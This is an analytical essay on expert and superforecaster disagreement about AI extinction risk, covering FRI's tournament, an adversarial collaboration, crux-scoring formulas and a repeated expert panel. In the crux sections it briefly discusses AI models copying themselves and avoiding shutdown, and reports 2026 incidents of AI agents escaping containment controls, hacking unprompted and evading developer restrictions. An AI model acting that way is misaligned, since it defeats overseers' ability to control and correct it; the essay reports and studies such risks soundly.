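The experts and superforecasters were closer together on risks with a historical record, which AI lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) points out that the past few centuries suggest about a 20% chance of a non-engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, before allowing for better medicine. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and both are reasonable adjustments for better medicine.

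The tournament's forecasts may be less reliable than they look, because people are bad at estimating the probability of very unlikely events. When FRI surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages, but one in 15 million when it used odds and different examples. An FRI employee, speaking for himself, thought this effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody tested the participants for it. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low.

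The participants could also have anchored on figures that FRI gave them. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had taken the published estimates of 5% to 10% as the most pessimistic respectable opinion and did not want to go above them. Anchoring doesn't explain the gap between the groups well, because both saw the same list, which should have pulled their estimates together. But if participants did anchor, the estimates within each group were not independent, so agreement within a group is weaker evidence that its members were right.

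### Four months of argument

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the original report on the tournament, found "minimal convergence of beliefs." Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, who could have earned money by persuading others. The eightfold difference in odds of extinction from AI remained after the two sides had read and answered each other's arguments. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not.

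Aumann's theorem says that honest people with the same prior, who know each other's probabilities and trust each other's reasoning, can't disagree like this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version, that the participants were probably not behaving like careful Bayesians. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when a question is too distant for the result to embarrass them. As support, they reported that the people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk.

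A more charitable explanation also fits the data. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Both sides are also protected from embarrassment, since a superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% is no more likely to be proved wrong in the next decade than an expert who puts it at 3%.

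Participants mostly blamed the debate itself. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that FRI had spread the discussion over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human ability to far beyond it. In his experience, the discussions produced most of their value in the first couple of weeks. None of the experts he met seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of them. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

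Others recalled working with a dozen anonymous usernames in written comment threads and waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. These complaints are plausible, and they make the tournament weak evidence about what good debate can do. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a smaller, more intensive study.

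A survey after the tournament helps show where the disagreement lies. Participants were asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI was defined as cheap AI that either can fully replace human labour or transforms the world as much as full replacement would.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
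| Extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The unconditional figures are lower than the earlier ones because they cover only the people who answered the survey. Assuming that AGI would arrive removed only about a sixth of the gap between the groups in log-odds, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly about whether it would arrive. The fraction is rough because the two questions described extinction slightly differently and fewer than 25 experts answered them. McCluskey guessed that about half of his team's disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. That could still be true, because people who agree that AI will replace human workers may disagree about how far it will surpass them.

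The participants most and least concerned about AI also made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so they would learn little from the results about who was right about AI risk.

### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, had argued before the tournament that questions like extinction need a different kind of score, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and good proxy outcomes are hard to find. They proposed intersubjective scores, which reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The main one is called reciprocal scoring. In its simplest form it works like this:

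1. An organiser randomly divides a pool of good forecasters into two panels that can't communicate.
2. She asks each member of one panel to predict the median forecast of the other panel, say for AI catastrophe by 2100.
3. When everyone has answered, she calculates each panel's actual median.
4. She pays each person according to how close the prediction was.

If q is a person's prediction and m is the other panel's actual median, the penalty could be

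penalty = (q − m)²

Scoring each panel on how well it predicts the other's forecasts avoids having to wait until 2100 for the outcome. The hope is that working out the answer carefully is the best way to predict a panel of careful people. If each panel expects the other to look for the truth, each has a reason to look for it too. But the same logic supports other strategies, such as copying the 5% in the background material, which earns a perfect score if everyone expects everyone else to do it.

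The tournament used a variant of reciprocal scoring in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the superforecasters and of the experts. Only the predictions about others counted towards the reciprocal score, so a participant could state an unusual opinion without losing points.

Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. Researchers scored some against the actual outcomes, some by reciprocal scoring, and some not at all. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts that were significantly more accurate than unscored ones and nearly as accurate as those scored against outcomes. The two scored groups also spent about the same amount of time and consulted about the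 same number of sources. According to the review, however, the set-up is closer to scoring people against a trusted substitute for the answer than to true reciprocal scoring. A second study applied the method to the effects of government policies, but nobody could observe the right answers, so it could show only that the method is workable.

### When four-fifths of the pool are pessimists

Suppose an organiser recruits 80 pessimists, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and 20 optimists, who put it at 1%. She divides them randomly into two panels of 50. Pessimists will almost certainly be a large majority in each, so both medians will be 20%.

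| Person | Own estimate | Prediction of the median | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who assumes that others agree with her | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Optimist who assumes that others agree with him | 1% | 1% | 0.036 |
| Optimist who knows who is in the pool | 1% | 20% | 0 |

This calculation does not depend on the true risk. If the true risk is 1%, the optimist who assumed that others agreed with him was right about it but got the worst score. If the organiser had recruited 80 optimists and 20 pessimists, both medians would be 1%, and a pessimist who assumed agreement would get the 0.036 penalty instead, even though AI would be just as dangerous.

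An older method, the Bayesian truth serum, does not automatically favour the majority. Drazen Prelec of MIT published it in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the pool will give each answer. If she chooses answer k, her score is

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. yⱼ is her own prediction of the share choosing answer j, and α is a positive number that the organiser chooses. The term before the plus sign is high when her answer is more common than people expected. The sum after it is zero if she predicted every share exactly, and negative otherwise.

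Suppose the organiser asks the same 100 people whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 5%. The 80 pessimists say yes and the 20 optimists say no. The table shows two sets of predictions they might make, with α equal to 1.

| | Pessimists predict | Optimists predict | Pessimist's score | Optimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists are more common than expected | 90% yes | 60% yes | −0.08 | +0.32 |
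| Optimists are rarer than expected | 75% yes | 70% yes | +0.07 | −0.29 |

In the top row, the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is about 13%, below the actual share of 20%, so the optimists' answer is surprisingly common and they win. In the bottom row, the geometric mean is 26%, above the actual share, so they lose. People's answers about AI are the same in both rows, and only their guesses about each other differ.

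Prelec proved that in a large pool, nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, provided that people share a prior about how opinions are distributed and each treats her own opinion as evidence about other people's. The "truth" in the method's name therefore means sincerity, and sincere answers can be inaccurate. If an optimist and a pessimist both answer honestly, at least one of them must be wrong.

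Answers that are more common than people predicted can be correct. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania probably also knows that many people will say Philadelphia, while those who say Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree. Comparing answers with predictions works here because knowing the fact helps a person predict the mistake. But in a pool of people who chose their field partly because of their beliefs about AI, someone can predict the answers very well just by knowing where the organiser advertised.

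### Why the best predictors gave lower risks

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. According to Clancy, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among the experts, the best fifth said 1.1% and the worst fifth 32%. He counted this as a reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates.

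He may be right, because predicting other people's forecasts takes care, knowledge of the arguments and a sense of how unusual one's own opinion is, all of which probably help with other questions too. There is also some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores make better short-range forecasts.

But the scoring method could produce the same pattern without any skill. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and everyone guesses that the median is halfway between its actual value and their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 32% will guess 16.5% and miss by 15.5 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 0.01% will guess about 0.5% and miss by half a point. With squared errors, the pessimist's penalty is nearly 1,000 times as large. Both are equally prone to assume that others resemble them, but the penalties differ because an estimate can be 99 points above a median of 1% and only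 one point below it. A ranking by this score would therefore put people with low estimates near the top whatever the true risk was. Measuring the errors in log-odds would remove much of this advantage.

Reciprocal scores may also depend on how well forecasters know one another. The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they had a good idea of what their colleagues would say, which is different from knowing about AI.

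The result would be stronger evidence if people who predicted others' forecasts well had also done better on the questions that later resolved, and had given lower risk estimates than people who did badly on those questions. In 2025, FRI could begin to check whether accuracy was linked to risk estimates.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median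 participant.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models: competition mathematics, exam questions in dozens of subjects, and questions about long passages of text. The last row covers gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

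| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The four results aren't independent, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if they are one surprise measured four times, the evidence favours the experts by only two or four to one.

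Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their AI results may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change instead of a better understanding of AI.

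Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

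Neither rule is any use for estimating the risk of extinction, which both would put at zero because it has never happened.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk, which is the most important result for people without outcome feedback. FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

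Participants' accuracy did not clearly correlate with their estimates of AI risk, so it gives an onlooker little reason to choose between the groups. If the more accurate forecasters had given mostly low estimates, or mostly high ones, he could have put more weight on those estimates, much as Cooke's method does. Ranking the participants by accuracy and listening mainly to the best would instead leave him with much the same range of opinion as before. The main reason for expecting the superforecasters to be right was their track record, but they were no more accurate than the experts in this tournament.

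The AI results don't prove the pessimists right either. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, was about 1%. The experts' estimate on the same assumption was 6%. So a superforecaster who saw the Olympiad result, admitted he had been quite wrong about the speed of AI, and became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 could raise his estimate of extinction and still put it well below the experts'.

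The lack of a correlation is uncertain. Even with all 169 participants, chance could hide a true correlation of about 0.15, and many had dropped out. Thirty-eight questions also measure accuracy only roughly, which makes any real relationship look weaker. More seriously, few of the resolved questions were about AI, and those measured its progress rather than the harm it did. Skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen might well be unrelated to skill at judging AI risk. A test limited to AI questions might have found a correlation, but with so few questions, the result would have been very noisy.

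Even a strong correlation between forecasting accuracy and views on AI risk would not have shown how dangerous AI is. Assigning low probabilities to dramatic events usually improves accuracy on short-run questions, so the most accurate participants could have been the least worried even if AI were very dangerous.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes will favour the experts by nine to one, and a no will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to one.

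## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Many participants in the 2022 tournament blamed its format for their failure to persuade each other, so FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, one subject and much more conversation. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the project.

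### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

FRI recruited 11 optimists, whom it called "sceptics", and 11 pessimists, whom it called "concerned". The optimists were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed FRI's staff or other participants. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. To find them, FRI started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

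Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The optimists prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might divide them. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the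 median pessimist spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median pessimist's odds were about 330 times the median optimist's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five optimists raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

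Little of this movement seems to have come from persuasion. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six pessimists said they had become less worried because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI. Another moved some of his probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive, and one gave no reason. Only one mentioned something an opponent might have taught them, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

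Some optimists and pessimists were also closer to each other than the group medians were. By the end, the most worried optimist put the risk at 2% and the least worried pessimist put it at 2.4%.

### How the study found and scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate on a larger question. FRI wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030. It asked participants for conditional forecasts, such as how likely they would think a catastrophe was if a particular event happened by 2030. Like the answers Tetlock collected from political experts, these forecasts commit people in advance to an interpretation of what happens.

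FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for forecasting questions. Every two weeks, staff turned about 11 of the best into questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. After collecting quick forecasts on 33 questions, FRI wrote four questions more carefully and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

For each question, participants gave the probability of the crux and the probability of catastrophe if the crux happened. FRI calculated what they should think if it did not happen from the standard rule

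P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

where U is the catastrophe and C is the crux. A pessimist whom the study calls Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%. She gave a 31.5% chance that METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, her estimate would rise to 30.5%. The rule implies that it would otherwise fall to 19.4%.

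The study's first measure, value of information, describes how much the answer to a question should change one person's belief on average. It depends on the distance between a new belief a and an old belief b:

K(a, b) = a ln(a / b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

value of information = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

FRI divided the result by the value of a perfect crystal ball, which would tell the person whether the catastrophe will happen:

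maximum value = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

For Yael, the question about METR has a value of 0.0073, about 1.4% of the 0.538 she would get from knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen. Blake, an optimist, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and said it would rise to 0.22% if METR found these abilities. For him, the question has about 0.01% of the maximum value.

The other measure, value of discrimination, describes how much a question should narrow the gap between two people. The study measured their disagreement by

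D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

value of discrimination = D now − [p × D if the crux happens + (1 − p) × D if it does not]

Here p combines the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so p is about 22%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
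| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |
| Average, weighted by p | | | 21.7 | 1.07 |

The question should therefore reduce their disagreement, as measured by D, by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, which is 5% of 22.7. Averaging the gaps directly gives about one point.

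This was the best result for any question due by 2030. FRI ranked all 121 pairings of an optimist with a pessimist by how much the question would help them, and Blake and Yael were the median pair.

### Why a crux cannot promise to persuade anyone

If Yael trusts her own forecasts, she can expect that the METR question will probably change her estimate, but not that it will lower it towards Blake's on average. She sees a 31.5% chance that her estimate will rise to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance that it will fall to 19.4%. The weighted average is 22.9%, her present estimate. The same is true of any crux for anyone who reasons consistently. If Yael expected the evidence to lower her estimate to 15% on average, she would already have a reason to say 15%.

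The one-point narrowing comes entirely from Blake and Yael's disagreement about what METR will find. Blake sees only a 15% chance of a finding that would alarm Yael, so he should expect her estimate to fall by 1.8 points, to about 21.1%. Yael expects no change on average. The study uses a compromise probability between theirs, so its expected narrowing also falls between the values their probabilities imply.

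The same arithmetic limits how often an optimist can expect to become a pessimist. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can coherently see at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a larger chance would push her average future estimate above 0.1%. A pessimist at 20% could coherently see up to an 81% chance of falling to 1% or below, if she would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. So a forecast that optimists will hardly move doesn't show that they are stubborn.

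### The strongest cruxes

The table gives the median forecasts for some of the questions that scored best on either measure. "Yes" and "no" are the estimated risks of existential catastrophe if the event does or does not happen by 2030. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not satisfy the rule above.

| Event by 2030 | Optimists' chance | Yes | No | Pessimists' chance | Yes | No |
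|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| The computing needed for the best results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 15% | 32% | 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% | 32% |
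| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia declare war on each other, for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 40% | 25% | 25% |

The METR question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting the quick and careful versions together. No other question was strongest for more than seven pairs. Both groups thought METR would probably not find the abilities, so most of the expected convergence would come from pessimists becoming slightly less worried after several uneventful years.

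If METR found them, the median optimist's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The gap in percentage points would hardly change, but the pessimists' odds would fall from about 330 times the optimists' to about 33 times. Measured by the ratio of odds, the finding would narrow the disagreement far more than the eight weeks of discussion did.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an almost perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they know whether it happened, they will agree almost completely. The real participants, however, disagreed about what METR would find, and disagreed even more about how dangerous the world would be given a particular finding.

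The answers to some questions should widen the disagreement between pessimists and optimists. One question was whether three of the five named researchers would halve their estimates. The median pessimist would drop to 6% if they did and rise to 32% if they didn't, while seven of the nine optimists who answered would not change their estimates either way. Since "no" is the likelier answer, the answer should widen the disagreement between the median pair by about 10%.

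Participants disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower concern about AI. The question that mattered most to the pessimists was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median pessimist gave this a 43% chance and the median optimist 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight said it would make catastrophe less likely, for example because it would show that people could control powerful AI. Each view had supporters among both the pessimists and the optimists. The other four participants said such growth would make no difference.

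Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing about AI risk if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, if a law required AI to be tested before deployment, or if AI became a partisan issue.

### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts partly make up for missing outcomes. In 2030, FRI will be able to score participants' forecasts of METR's findings and see whether they revise their estimates of catastrophe as they said they would. But it won't be able to check whether the revisions were right. If METR finds the abilities, and Yael and Blake revise as they said they would, their estimates will be 30.5% and 0.22%.

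The forecasts also seem unstable. FRI asked twice about two events in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median pessimist said that such events would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When FRI reworded the question and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, lower than most of the pessimists' initial forecasts. Those hour-long answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A forecaster could easily end up near the bottom of that range by expecting such deaths to frighten governments into action, or near the top by taking them as proof that people have lost control.

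People may also fail to predict their own reactions. The pessimists often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three lowered theirs during the project because of the policy response to GPT-4.

The ranking of cruxes is uncertain too. With 11 people in each group, FRI could not reliably rank many of the questions, and the best of 33 noisy results tends to look better than it is. On the other hand, FRI scored each question separately, and several unwelcome answers together might change people's minds more than any one would.

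### Where the cruxes stood in October 2026

None of the cruxes in the table had clearly come true by October 2026, with more than four years left. No two of the four powers had declared war on each other, and no field of AI seems to have cut the computing it needs a hundredfold within a month. The questions about superforecasters and safety researchers depend on what those people will say by 2030.

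The METR question has come closer to a "yes". AI models have shown some of the relevant skills in tests, and in several incidents during 2026 AI agents got past the controls meant to contain them. But no evaluator seems to have concluded that a model has all three abilities. This is hard to judge partly because the question doesn't specify how difficult avoiding shutdown has to be. It might be enough for a model to rent servers from several companies, so that some copies survive if one company shuts down the others, or the model might have to do something much harder, such as break into secure data centres and run there undetected.

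The answer to another question may already be debatable. The question asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Optimists gave this a 5% chance and pessimists 30%. This behaviour includes hacking without instructions and trying to get round the developers' restrictions. AI agents did such things in 2026, and developers stopped some of the training runs involved. A pessimist could count that as a "yes", while an optimist could reply that stopping a run does not destroy a system. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen this kind of problem, noting that people who expect dangerous AI will imagine an alarming event when they read a question, while people who don't will imagine one that only technically meets the criteria.

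On other questions, little has changed, or events have gone the other way. A fall in corporate AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured both groups, but investment has grown enormously. Governments have not agreed on an enforced six-month pause in AI research. Pessimists gave an 80% chance to a US national law requiring tests before deployment, and optimists gave it 10%, but the United States has no such law.

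AI has made clearer progress in mathematics, where it has proved new results. Optimists had given a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems, twice the pessimists' figure. But this success does little to settle the disagreement, because a "yes" on that question would leave the median pessimist's risk estimate at 20% instead of 24%, and the median optimist's at 0.12% instead of 0.10%.

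The absence of a METR finding so far is also weak evidence. About 45% of the period from May 2023 to the end of 2030 has passed. If a finding was equally likely at any time in that period, its absence so far favours the optimists' 1% over the pessimists' 25% by only about 1.13 to 1. A finding tomorrow would favour the pessimists by about 25 to 1, but neither result would settle who is right about catastrophe.

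### Four explanations of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why the groups disagreed. One was that the groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. A survey at the end counts against this, because when participants listed the other side's best arguments, the lists closely matched what that side had written. Pessimists knew that optimists distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be very hard. Optimists knew that pessimists expected AI systems with many different goals to seek power and resist being switched off. Seven of the 11 optimists and six of the 11 pessimists were satisfied with the other group.

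The study calls this evidence "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. The optimists also did extra reading, met outside experts and put in more than twice as many hours as the pessimists, so the study was a more thorough test of whether pessimists' arguments persuade optimists than of whether optimists' arguments persuade pessimists.

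Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did, as the forecasts about METR show, but the best crux accounted for only about 5% of the disagreement between the median pair. Participants gained a little more from the questions most informative to them individually. For the median pessimist, the best question was about 5% as informative as knowing the outcome in advance, and for the median optimist about 10%.

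Different expectations about the longer term explain more of the disagreement. The median optimist gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the median pessimist gave 88%. But the median pessimist expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median optimist expected this in 2450. Optimists argued that a few essential tasks would still need people, that robots would lag far behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

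The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and counted more kinds of harm. These included extinction, the death of half of humanity, and a fall in average well-being to below four on a ten-point scale.

| At least one of these harms from AI | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
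| At some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The optimists' first three figures add up to about 40%, not 30%, because each is a separate median.

This is the closest the groups came to agreement, but they agreed only about the total risk. They still disagreed about when the harm would come, which matters to anyone deciding what to do this decade, and about how likely its worst form was. The median pessimist gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median optimist gave 0.02%.

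The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the world in general. Optimists tended to list everything that must go wrong before humanity dies out, while pessimists listed everything that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance, multiplying the chances gives about a 3% risk of extinction by the optimists' method and 97% by the pessimists'. The groups differ over which outcome needs a special explanation. Optimists pointed out that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while pessimists pointed out that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived.

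The groups also trusted different people. The most informative event for the optimists was superforecasters changing their minds, while the most informative event due by 2030 for the pessimists was safety researchers changing theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than deferring to the group. Even so, this is a poor way to correct a shared mistake, because if every superforecaster waits for other superforecasters to become worried, they may all wait a long time.

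The evidence for this explanation is mainly participants' comments. The researchers did not test whether the same people would split the same way over nuclear power or genetic engineering.

### Whether the choice of participants decided the result

FRI chose people because they disagreed strongly, which may have made them unlikely to change their minds. The optimists had already spent months in the tournament hearing arguments about AI risk without accepting them. Many of the pessimists worked on AI risk professionally. Anyone a good argument could easily have moved to an estimate of 5% had probably moved before FRI started recruiting, and so did not qualify for either group.

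The participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the problem, with moderators and pay for their time, and still hardly changed their views. That is good evidence about committed opponents, who often lead the public debate, but much weaker evidence about a newly hired evaluator or a civil servant who has never thought about the question. To learn about such people, FRI would have to recruit participants with middling or unsettled views and give them the same eight weeks.

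Selection can also make a group's estimates shift when nobody has learned anything. Estimates of this kind vary from week to week, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. This regression to the mean might explain part of the pessimists' fall from 25% to 20%, but the effect may be small because FRI chose them mainly for the views it expected them to hold.

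Adversarial collaborations sometimes change minds. Among scholars who had taken part in others, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Fifteen of FRI's 22 participants also changed their numbers, but mostly only slightly, so the two results are hard to compare. Some of the scholars also had an advantage over FRI's participants because they could run a study together and find out when each side's intuition held.

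## Repeated surveys of AI experts, 2023 to 2026

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed the minds of the optimists and pessimists in FRI's 2023 study, but watching AI develop for several years might change them more. The cleanest test is to ask the same people the same question more than once, because the results of a survey that recruits new people each time can change even when nobody has changed their mind.

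### The same people, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in 2025, questions the same people about once a month. It began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI picked them largely for their standing in these fields rather than at random. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

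In the summer of 2025, FRI asked the panel how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each person divided 100% probability among the levels. Someone who gave 50% to level 7, 30% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 would have an expected level of 7.7.

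FRI asked again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap halved because the superforecasters moved in the same direction as the experts but about twice as far. In 2025 the superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome. By 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century", which 53% of the experts also thought most likely.

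About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised their answer by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A point is nearly three times the original gap between the groups, so many small changes could have produced the narrowing. At least 75 of the original experts missed one of the two surveys, and they may have changed their minds differently from those who answered both.

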